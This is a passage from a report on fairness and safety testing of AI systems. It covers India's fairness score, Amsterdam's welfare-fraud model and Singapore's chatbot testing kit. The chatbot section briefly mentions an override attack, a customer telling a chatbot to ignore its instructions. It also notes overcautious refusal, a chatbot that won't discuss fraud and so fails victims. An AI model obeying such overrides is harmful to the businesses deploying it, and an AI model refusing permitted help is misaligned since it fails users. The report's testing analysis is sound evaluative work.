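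The bank could ask a sample of customers to volunteer their race, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. It could also guess race from names and addresses, but wrong guesses usually make the gap look smaller. For example, suppose the bank measures the 10-point gap between women and men by guessing gender from first names, and puts 20% of each group in the wrong one. The "women" now include some men, so their true positive rate comes out at 72% instead of 70%. The "men" come out at 78% instead of 80%, and the gap shrinks to six points. This assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's decisions. If they are related, the gap could look either too small or too large. A margin of error doesn't account for wrong guesses or for differences between people who answer and those who don't, because it measures only chance variation between samples.

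### India's single fairness rating

Singapore's scheme gives a company several gaps and lets it judge them. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of the telecoms department, has tried to combine such gaps into one rating. Its initial consultation, on a voluntary assessment, closed in March 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert. TEC released its standard, TEC 57050:2023, on 7 July 2023, OpenGov Asia reported. Companies can use the standard to assess themselves or hire an independent auditor, according to OpenGov Asia's *India Advancing Responsible AI* (2024).

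*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) describes a three-step procedure. First, the assessor fills in a questionnaire about possible sources of bias and rates the risk as high, medium or low, which helps determine how much test data the assessor needs and how large a gap is acceptable. Second, the assessor chooses fairness metrics and sets a threshold for each. Third, the assessor compares outcomes across features such as race, gender and age in various scenarios, before and after the system goes into use. The standard focuses on tables of data and on models trained with known outcomes. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, two of whom are from TEC, want to extend it to images, text and generative AI.

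Industry commenters on the draft supported a common method but questioned whether it would suit every sector. nasscom (2023), India's technology industry association, recommended trying it on government systems such as Digi Yatra, which uses face recognition at airports. That trial would be useful, but the standard is a poor fit for face recognition because it is built around tabular data.

#### From five gaps to one score

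Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal introduced the combined rating in their 2022 paper. For each sensitive feature, the assessor calculates several fairness metrics and notes how far each one is from its ideal value, which is 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio. The Bias Index is the square root of the average squared distance:

Bias Index = √( sum of squared distances / number of metrics )

The Fairness Score combines the features in the same way and subtracts the result from 1:

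Fairness Score = 1 − √( sum of squared Bias Indexes / number of features )

The paper treats a Bias Index of up to 0.1 as unbiased and a Fairness Score of at least 0.9 as fair. Both cut-offs come from a 10% tolerance, which the paper compares with the 20% in America's "four-fifths rule" for hiring. That 1978 rule treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The 0.9 cut-off is a convention, since the paper allows narrower or wider tolerances for different uses.

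Our bank can calculate five metrics from its model's decisions. The approval rates differ by 0.08 and have a ratio of 0.85, which is 0.15 from the ideal. The true positive rates differ by 0.10, the false positive rates differ by 0.05, and the average of those two gaps (average odds) is 0.075. The Bias Index is 0.096 and the Fairness Score is 0.904, so the model officially counts as fair, but small changes in method reverse that result.

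| Method | Fairness Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| All five metrics, with women's approval rate divided by men's | 0.904 | Fair |
| All five metrics, with men's approval rate divided by women's | 0.895 | Not fair |
| Only the approval ratio (women's divided by men's) and the true positive gap | 0.874 | Not fair |
| Those two metrics, plus a second sensitive feature with no gaps at all | 0.911 | Fair |

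The formula has no explicit weights, but the choice of metrics effectively sets them. For instance, including average odds counts the true positive and false positive gaps a second time. Adding a feature without gaps makes the gaps in other features count for less in the overall score, although the Bias Index for gender would still be 0.126, above its limit. A certificate should therefore give every Bias Index next to the overall score.

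Chance affects this score too, because every random deviation, once squared, adds to the penalty. On a test of 100 women and 100 men, a perfectly fair version of the bank's model would score about 0.93 on average.

#### A pass that should worry an assessor

Agarwal and colleagues tested their score on three public datasets and found severe bias where they expected it. A model trained on American census data to predict high incomes scored 0.65, and its Bias Index was 0.49 for marital status, 0.31 for gender and 0.19 for race.

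The results for a German credit dataset are more troubling. The original model scored 0.896, just below the pass mark. After the researchers balanced the training data by sex, the new model scored 0.914, which counts as fair under the paper's standard.

| Metric | Original model | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in favourable outcomes, training data | −0.085 | 0 |
| Ratio of favourable outcomes, training data | 0.88 | 1 |
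| True positive rate difference | 0.068 | −0.089 |
| False positive rate difference | 0.133 | 0.167 |
| Average odds difference | −0.101 | −0.039 |
| Fairness Score | 0.896 | 0.914 |

After balancing, the model went from fail to pass even though its errors became more unequal. Two of the five metrics describe the training data, so balancing that data automatically made them perfect. Of the three that describe the model's decisions, the true positive and false positive gaps both grew. A score based on those three alone would have fallen from 0.896 to 0.888. The false positive gap of 0.167 is also outside the paper's 10% tolerance band.

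The test sample was also small. The original German dataset covers 1,000 applicants, 300 of them bad risks, and the researchers kept 15% for testing. The original false positive gap therefore depended on about 45 bad risks, women and men combined. With so few cases, the difference between 0.896 and 0.914 means little.

In a third dataset, about insurance customers, the score errs in the other direction. The paper finds no significant gender bias there, and the three gaps in the model's decisions are close to zero, yet the score is 0.888. This is because of the ratio for the training data. When an outcome is rare, a small difference can produce an alarming ratio. Here, about 10% of women and 14% of men wanted the product, a difference of only 3.4 points but a ratio of 0.75.

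These weaknesses matter beyond India. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes*, a 2026 technical paper, repeats the cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9. Agarwal and Nene report that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has included both measures in a draft recommendation on voice chatbots.

### Nishpaksh, the tool that automates the standard

*Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents an open-source tool that takes an assessor through all three steps and produces a report for certification. Avinash Agarwal, a telecoms department official, co-wrote this paper, the paper that introduced the score, and the 2025 summary of the standard.

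The tool's survey covers seven areas: data, model, pipeline and infrastructure, user interface, deployment, human oversight, and the system as a whole. The assessor rates each from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high), and the tool takes a weighted average of the ratings. Suppose six areas get a 2 and the system as a whole gets a 5. With equal weights, the average is 2.4, which rounds to low risk. If the last area counts double, the average is 2.75, which rounds to medium. Under the standard, that difference in risk level can change both the test data and the thresholds. One sign of high risk in the survey is a significant difference in error rates between groups, but the assessor only measures error rates later, in the third step.

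Nishpaksh makes an important improvement on AI Verify by calculating 95% confidence intervals. It does this by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from the test data, recalculating the metric for each and seeing how much it varies. However, the paper's main table of results gives single figures without intervals.

That table covers three models that predict reoffending from the COMPAS data on American defendants. The researchers trained a "fair" baseline with a constraint meant to equalise predictions between groups. They trained the other two without it, one using race and one using gender.

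| Metric | "Fair" baseline | Race-bias model | Gender-bias model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in positive predictions | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Ratio of positive predictions, minus 1 | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| True positive rate difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalized odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |

Zero is ideal in every row. Prakash and colleagues describe the baseline as the closest to parity, but the race-bias model is closer on all five metrics. The constraint should have brought the baseline's figure in the top row near zero, but it is almost 19 points. The columns may compare different groups, or someone may have mixed them up.

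The bottom row can't be right either. The paper defines equalized odds as the sum of the true positive and false positive gaps, ignoring their signs, and average odds as half the sum with the signs included. Equalized odds must therefore be at least twice the size of average odds, but the table gives the same size for both.

It is also unclear whom the errors hurt. The formulas treat a prediction of 1 as the favourable outcome, but in the dataset 1 means reoffending. Unless the researchers reversed the coding, a false negative is a defendant who reoffended after the model predicted they would not, so the error favours the defendant. The researchers, however, interpret high false negative rates in disadvantaged groups as a sign that the model harms them.

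Nishpaksh also changes the Bias Index to measure the distance from the baseline model, rather than from the ideal value as in the 2022 formula. The paper gives no Bias Index or Fairness Score for the three models, but readers can calculate the index both ways from the five metrics in its table.

| Model | Bias Index, distance from ideal | Bias Index, distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| "Fair" baseline | 0.38 | 0 |
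| Race-bias model | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Gender-bias model | 0.41 | 0.76 |

All three models fail by a wide margin when compared with the ideal, and the race-bias model does best. The baseline gets a perfect result when the models are compared with the baseline, because it is compared with itself. A developer who supplied a biased baseline could earn a high rating for any model that shared its bias. TEC could prevent this by requiring the original formula.

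The tool's makers want it to suit Indian conditions, where caste, region and economic background can all be sources of bias. Their experiment used the race and sex of American defendants, so it provides no evidence of how well the tool detects bias by caste.

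## Whether a bias score can establish fairness

Larger samples and correct formulas would make bias checks more reliable, but the tester would still have to choose a metric, and that choice can determine whether a model looks fair. In the dispute over COMPAS, a US tool for scoring defendants, the journalists and the company both reported correct figures. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that one equation connects the two sides' findings.

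### Why the metrics conflict

The equation follows from the confusion matrix. Suppose an agency uses a model to flag people for fraud investigations, so a "positive" is now bad news for the person concerned. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that really has done something wrong. In a group of N people:

- The model correctly flags TPR × p × N people, where TPR is the true positive rate.
- It wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N people, where FPR is the false positive rate.
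- A share PPV of its flags are correct (the positive predictive value), so there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for each correct one.

The number of correct flags times that last ratio must equal the number of wrong flags. N cancels out, which leaves:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Suppose the agency has two groups of 1,000 people. In both, the model finds 80% of the wrongdoers, and 80% of its flags are correct.

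| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Wrongdoers | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Innocent people | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The agency can call the model fair because a flag is equally reliable in both groups. But innocent people in group A are four times as likely to be investigated as innocent people in group B, and they may well consider the model unfair.

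The agency can equalise the false positive rates, but then the groups will differ in how often a flag is correct or in the share of wrongdoers it finds. If it let group B's false positive rate rise to 20% and still found 80% of the wrongdoers there, it would flag 160 people correctly and 160 wrongly, so only half of that group's flags would be correct. If it instead cut group A's rate to 5% and kept 80% of that group's flags correct, it would find only 100 of the group's 500 wrongdoers.

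In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the tool had equal predictive values and true positive rates for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The base rates may be biased, because "reoffending" here means a new arrest. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, this calculation counts the extra arrests as extra crime.

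Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people who score 0.3 turn out positive. The average score must also be the same in both groups for people who turn out positive, and the same in both groups for people who turn out negative.

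Algebra shows why these conditions conflict. Let y be the average score of the wrongdoers and x the average score of the innocent. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y). With a base rate of 50%, x must equal 1 − y. With a base rate of 20%, x must equal (1 − y) / 4. Both equations can hold for the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, meaning the model never makes a mistake.

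The theorem therefore has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. When two groups have the same base rate, a model can meet all three conditions and still be useless, because giving everybody the same score is enough to meet them. The theorem also applies to human decision-makers, so replacing the model with a caseworker doesn't avoid the conflict.

### How close a model can get

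Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, accept the theorem but think people overstate its implications. Practitioners rarely need exact equality, and a difference of two, five or even ten percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. Bell and colleagues rewrote the equations with a tolerance for each metric, so anyone who knows the two base rates and the tolerances can work out which combinations of error rates are possible before building a model. In experiments on five real datasets, they found models that came close to equality on several supposedly incompatible metrics at once.

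If the base rates in the example are changed to 50% and 40%, and both groups have a predictive value and a true positive rate of 80%, their false positive rates are 20% and 13.3%. If the agency allows the second group's predictive value to fall to 77% and its true positive rate to rise to 82%, that group's false positive rate becomes 16.3%. The gaps between the groups on all three measures are then below four percentage points, which many regulators would probably accept.

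Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that approximate fairness requires roughly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The two papers are compatible because a ten-point difference in base rates can count as "roughly equal" if the tolerance is wide enough.

I would be more careful with another finding, that several metrics are often easier to satisfy when an organisation can select only a few people, which is partly due to arithmetic.

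If the agency in the first example flagged so few people that it found only 20% of the wrongdoers in each group, the false positive rates would fall to 5% and 1.25%. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 3.75, but innocent people in group A would still be four times as likely to face an investigation as those in the other group. A test that allows a fixed gap in percentage points can therefore make a model look fair because it flags very few people.

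### Who should choose the metric

A government can still choose one metric and defend the choice, despite the theorem. A legislature could decide that innocent people in every group must face the same risk of a welfare investigation, and accept that flags will be more reliable in some groups than in others. Voters could object to that choice, and two agencies' results would become comparable. But a rule for welfare investigations may not suit cancer screening, where a missed case can be worse than a false alarm, so the legislature or a regulator would have to choose a metric for each use.

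Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", which is a good reason for someone with public authority to decide which errors matter. Existing schemes often leave that decision to others. AI Verify leaves it to the company. In Agarwal and Nene's five-layer framework, governments and multilateral organisations are primarily responsible for laws, but academia, researchers and industry are primarily responsible for tools and metrics, so a professor or a company can end up making the decision.

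### What European courts weigh

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that only judges and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to make such decisions. Their subject is EU non-discrimination law, and in particular indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A claimant has to present enough evidence to require an answer (a *prima facie* case), and the other side can then try to justify the rule. Courts decide several things case by case:

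- how many people the rule reaches;
- which group it disadvantages;
- whom to compare that group with;
- whether the harm is serious and widespread enough;
- which evidence to admit.

Someone who runs a fairness toolkit settles most of these questions by choosing a column of data and a formula. A lending case shows how contestable that choice can be. In *Jyske Finans*, a claimant challenged a Danish requirement that car-loan applicants from non-EU countries provide extra identification. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the claim of ethnic discrimination, partly because a person's country of birth does not establish their ethnic group. A Swedish court took a broader view, accepting that a job's language requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, although it found the requirement justified.

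European judges also avoid fixed limits, usually writing that a rule affects "considerably more" or "far more" women than men. In one case, the Court found discrimination where women made up 80% of the people affected. In another, an adviser to the Court suggested that 60% would probably be too low. A smaller disparity may be enough if it has lasted for years. The European Court of Human Rights has also accepted smaller disparities when the rule affected a minority such as the Roma.

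Wachter and colleagues think courts sometimes choose poor statistics. Judges have sometimes looked at whether the protected group makes up most of the people harmed. This works fairly well for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. A company with 100 white employees and ten Black employees could harm all ten Black employees and still pass the test by harming ten white employees too.

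#### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues propose a statistic called conditional demographic disparity as better evidence. The tester sorts people by a relevant attribute, such as the university department they applied to. Within each category, the tester then compares the protected group's share of the people who lost out with its share of those who succeeded. A higher share among those who lost out indicates a disparity.

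One example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and only 35% of female applicants. Figures for six departments show how this gap arose.

| | Women's share of those admitted | Women's share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All six departments together | 32% | 46% |
| After allowing for department | 42% | 40% |

Half of the men had applied to one of two departments that admitted more than 60% of their applicants, compared with only 7% of the women. Once the comparison accounts for department, the apparent bias against women becomes a small bias in their favour.

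Unlike error rates, the statistic needs no ground truth, so our bank could include the applicants it refused. Somebody still has to decide which factors to adjust for. Adjusting for salary would probably shrink the bank's gender gap, which is reasonable if salary is a legitimate ground for refusing a loan, but less so if the salaries themselves reflect discrimination. Wachter and colleagues want courts to decide which adjustments are appropriate and how large a disparity is too large. They want software to produce the figures routinely as an early warning, without a pass or fail.

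This is a convincing argument against automating the verdict, but case-by-case judgement has drawbacks too, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. It has produced contradictory tests across Europe, and it lets would-be discriminators choose the metric that makes them look best. People rejected by an algorithm may never learn that it treated others better, so they have no reason to go to court. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that moral assumptions often remain implicit in EU case law as well as in computer science.

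### What a fixed threshold gains and loses

The United States uses a numerical threshold, while Europe describes its standard in words. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact". Anyone can calculate the ratio, employers know the limit in advance, and an agency can use the ratio to decide which of thousands of employers to examine first.

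The four-fifths rule was meant to be only one part of deciding a case. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) explains that an employer with a low ratio can defend its selection test by showing that the test is valid and serves a business need, and that the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that has less adverse impact and costs the employer little more. Under the regulation, which *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reproduces, the agencies may also consider results from a longer period or from similar uses of the test elsewhere if the numbers are too small to be reliable. A toolkit that borrows only the figure of 0.8 omits the employer's defense, the claimant's response and the provision for small samples.

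As with the bank's error rates, an employer can pass a test that compares acceptance rates but fail one that compares rejection rates. If it accepts 90% of men and 75% of women, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.83, which passes, but it rejects women two and a half times as often as men. An employer could also pass while rejecting the best women and choosing at random among the rest.

A fixed limit also changes behaviour. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* found that the rule significantly affects the practices of companies that sell hiring software. This is useful if it makes them test for disparities at all, but a vendor whose product scores 0.81 has little reason to aim for 0.95.

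### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair model. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and in more than half of cases they find no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share of them justified and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

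Much of the public evidence comes from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reprints the main article, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis. The city gave the journalists its code and ran their tests on its own data.

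The model used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had decided which of those cases were "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had judged immigrants more harshly, the model could reproduce that bias.

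#### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports calculated several fairness measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

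The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. But if two groups have the same false positive share, blameless applicants are more likely to be flagged in the group where they make up a smaller proportion. The figures imply that city staff judged 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. With those base rates, a model that met the city's standard perfectly would flag a blameless non-Dutch applicant about 1.3 times as often as a blameless Dutch one.

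For another model, which helped to find illegal holiday rentals, Amsterdam's data scientists chose the false positive rate instead. In their account, which accompanies Muhammad's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), they also warn that dividing people into groups is subjective, and give the definition of "Western" countries as an example. So Amsterdam used different definitions of fairness for two of its investigation models, and gave a sensible explanation for each.

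#### The correction

The city first tested Smart Check on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Staff rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

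To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. It gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more among the cases worth investigating, and did the opposite among the other cases. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups.

Other gaps grew substantially, including the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and the difference in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which overstates the theorem. When base rates differ, no imperfect model can equalise every measure, but a very unequal model can still improve on several at once.

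In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, asked the city to stop, arguing that the system was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. No bias score could resolve that objection. The city removed age and some other variables from the model and carried on.

#### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

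According to the journalists, the model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved one. The city, however, reports on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' documents are inconsistent on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, and without parallel screening it is difficult to compare the two methods.

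Chance may explain part of the reversal. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the 22% difference would be within the margin of error. At 20% and 24.4%, the same relative difference would be just outside it. The pilot applicants also differed from the training cases. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but finds the new bias harder to explain.

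The project team wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that it would prevent unintended discrimination. The council later agreed. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The decision is defensible, since the city had made the absence of discrimination a condition and could not show that the model met it. But it sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city had itself found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, and who would therefore have failed the same condition.

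### What a good score predicts

Amsterdam's pilot was short and covered one city, so it can't show how often systems that score well on bias before launch do worse in use. Measuring that would take a study that compares scores before launch with outcomes afterwards across many systems. Hiring data offer related evidence on a larger scale.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines recommendations by pymetrics, a vendor whose software influences hiring at many employers. Across all the data, the software selected other racial groups at lower rates than white applicants, but each group's rate was more than 80% of the white rate, so the vendor would pass the four-fifths test overall. The study argues that the test should instead be applied to each position separately.

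An overall score can hide disparities in individual jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. For the first job, the software recommends 30 of the Black applicants and 50 of the white ones, a ratio of 0.6. For the second, the numbers are reversed. The combined ratio is 1, even though Black applicants for the first job were at a disadvantage. An employer who buys software because of the vendor's overall score still has to test it on the employer's own vacancies.

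The wording of a published result also matters, because it can claim more than the test supported. Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register says that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry now lists the model as out of use, but it still made that claim after an update in September 2025, nearly two years after the pilot ended in doubt. The city's test supported a narrower statement, which the pilot did not disprove: on a named set of past applications, at the time of the test, the corrected model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants.

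## Testing accuracy and behaviour on standard question sets

Amsterdam could count Smart Check's mistakes because the model either flagged an application or didn't. A bank's chatbot can word its reply to one question in thousands of ways, many of which may be correct, and it may answer differently when a customer asks again. It can also make errors that don't fit in a confusion matrix, such as inventing a refund policy or telling one customer about another's overdraft. To test such a system, somebody has to write questions, collect the answers and decide which are acceptable.

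IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) contains Singapore's voluntary instructions for this kind of testing. It covers applications built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. IMDA wants companies to test the finished application as well as its parts. Besides the model, an application usually has standing instructions from the company (the system prompt), documents it searches, and filters that screen questions and answers. Any of these can cause a failure or hide one. For example, an application may give the right answer after looking up the wrong document.

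A free companion tool, Project Moonshot, sends the questions and scores the answers. It dates from May 2024, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### Choosing the risks and the questions

A company first decides which of five risks matter for its application. IMDA lists "core benchmarks", ready-made question sets for common situations, but in January 2026 the list had large gaps.

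| Risk | Example at a bank | Core benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | The chatbot invents a fee waiver | Sets on Singapore's law and on facts about Singapore and South-East Asia, all in development |
| Bias in decision making | A recruitment assistant marks women down | None |
| Undesirable content | The chatbot insults a customer's religion | AILuminate, for Western settings; local sets in development |
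| Data leakage | The chatbot reveals another customer's balance | None |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | A customer tells the chatbot to ignore its instructions, and it does | Several, including sets from Meta and Microsoft |

IMDA left out bias because the definition of fairness differs for each use. A company that wants to check its recruitment assistant for bias therefore has to build its own test. However, the foundation's FAQ lists bias and data leakage among the risks that Moonshot's core benchmarks cover.

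To test our bank's chatbot for accuracy, staff could collect the questions customers ask most, add some where a wrong answer would be costly, and write a model answer to each. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one. Software can also generate questions and answers from the bank's own documents. This is quick, but an outdated fee in a document will also end up in the answer key.

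Questions about harmful content should range from the openly malicious to the innocent. Singapore's AI Safety Institute points out in *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* that routine use can cause the same failures as an attack. The question set should also include questions that the chatbot ought to answer. A chatbot that refuses to discuss fraud will never help a fraudster, but it also can't help a customer who has just lost her savings to fraud.

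### Scoring the answers

Answers with only one correct form are the easiest to score. The foundation's FAQ gives the example of a true-or-false question about whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. A simple rule can compare the reply with the answer key and will give the same score every time.

Scoring rules work badly on free text. One common method counts the words that a reply shares with the reference answer, so it penalises "couch" where the reference answer has "sofa". It can also give a high score to a serious mistake, since "you can get a refund" and "you cannot get a refund" differ by one word.

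For longer replies, IMDA recommends splitting the text into separate claims and calculating two figures:

Precision = accurate claims in the reply / all claims in the reply

Completeness = accurate claims in the reply / all claims in the model answer

Suppose a full answer on how to close an account has eight points. A chatbot makes five claims, and four of them are correct. Its precision is 80% (four of five) and its completeness is 50% (four of eight). Which figure matters more depends on the use. A customer can ask a follow-up question, but a lawyer who asks for every termination clause in a contract may not notice that one is missing.

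If there is no reference answer, the tester can check whether the source documents support each claim in the chatbot's response, which is called grounding. This does not test whether the documents themselves are correct, so a chatbot that repeats an out-of-date fee from them still gets full marks.

#### When a model marks the exam

Splitting and checking thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so testers often use another language model with marking instructions. IMDA warns that such a judge may give inconsistent results between runs, score longer answers higher, or have the same weakness it is supposed to detect. IMDA wants human experts to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

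When reviewers check a judge against experts, the share of unsafe answers it catches is more useful than its overall rate of agreement. If 95% of a chatbot's answers are safe, a judge that labels every answer safe will agree with the experts 95% of the time and catch none of the unsafe ones. A random sample of 200 answers would contain only about ten unsafe ones from which to estimate the share caught, so reviewers need to look for more of them deliberately.

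A judge can also distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers 10% of the time in both English and Malay. If the judge catches 90% of them in English but only half in Malay, and raises no false alarms, the chatbot will score 91% in English and 95% in Malay. With a 95% pass mark, it would pass only in Malay, although it is equally unsafe in both languages.

Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom have jointly tested models in several languages. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary, the two aims were to compare model judges with human ones and to develop a common approach to safety tests in different languages. Both aims are sensible, because a country that relies on another's model judge needs to know how well it handles the local language.

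Moonshot reduces test results to a letter grade. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* walks through an earlier version, in which the user picks a test for data disclosure, chooses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, decides how many prompts to run, and gets a grade from A to E. How far an A can be trusted depends on how many prompts were run and how often the judge was wrong.

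### A CV with a different name

The bias checks in earlier sections needed a record of each person's group and the true outcome. Testers can check a language model for bias without either, by changing one detail that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the decision changes. IMDA calls this perturbation testing.

Suppose our bank uses a language model to shortlist job applicants. The bank's staff take 200 CVs and submit each one twice, changing only the name from "Daniel Lee" to "Michelle Lee". The results in this example are invented.

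| | Michelle shortlisted | Michelle rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel shortlisted | 96 | 14 |
| Daniel rejected | 6 | 84 |

The decision changed for 20 CVs, or 10%. Before calling this bias, the bank should submit each CV twice under the same name. If 8% of decisions still change, most of the 10% is just inconsistency. IMDA advises fixing such inconsistency before drawing conclusions about bias.

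The direction of the changes is more informative. Fourteen favoured Daniel and six favoured Michelle. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so the bank has grounds for suspicion but not much more. If the same proportions appeared in 2,000 CVs, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

A single pair of names is also a narrow test. Names can suggest race, religion, age and class as well as gender, so the bank should use many. Other details in a CV may also suggest the applicant's gender. In Singapore, "completed National Service" suggests a male citizen, and combining it with the name Michelle may affect the model's output for reasons unrelated to sexism. IMDA recommends varying such clues, alone and in combination, and reading the model's explanations. For example, the model might shortlist both applicants but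 describe only Michelle as naturally caring.

Changing the name, like swapping the gender code in a loan file, leaves any career breaks unchanged. A model that rejects everyone with a career break could pass this test perfectly, so the bank still needs the group comparisons described earlier.

The testing firm Asenion used a similar method on a tool from Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company, that scores job candidates' interview answers. Asenion created artificial candidates who gave the same answers but differed in gender and race, then applied the American four-fifths rule, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. That rule is too lenient for this test. A tool that shortlisted 41 women for every 50 equally good men would pass with a ratio of 0.82, and although differences in qualifications might explain that gap among real applicants, they can't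 explain it when the answers are identical.

### Setting the pass mark

IMDA sets no universal pass mark, for much the same reason that AI Verify has none. Each company sets its own threshold, preferably before testing, so that it can't change it to suit the score.

IMDA recommends accepting no test failures of the most serious kind, such as helping terrorists. For other failures, a company can set the threshold by comparing its application with human staff, a competitor, the underlying model or its own previous version. It can also base the threshold on a quick trial run, but this is the weakest option because the application's own results then influence the threshold. Companies may lower a threshold after testing if they document the reasons.

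Litmus, the Singapore government's service for testing its agencies' chatbots, has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe answers. GovTech, the agency that built it, justifies the threshold by arguing that most users are harmless and that no application can stop every ingenious attacker. A failure in a high-stakes area, such as misleading citizens with harmful advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

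#### Is 95% really 95%?

Suppose our bank adopts the same threshold and its chatbot gives 190 safe answers to 200 prompts. That is exactly 95%, but a different 200 prompts would probably have produced a different score. The simple margin of error used earlier for gaps between groups works poorly near 100%. (For 200 safe answers out of 200, it would be zero.) A better choice is the Wilson interval:

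[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

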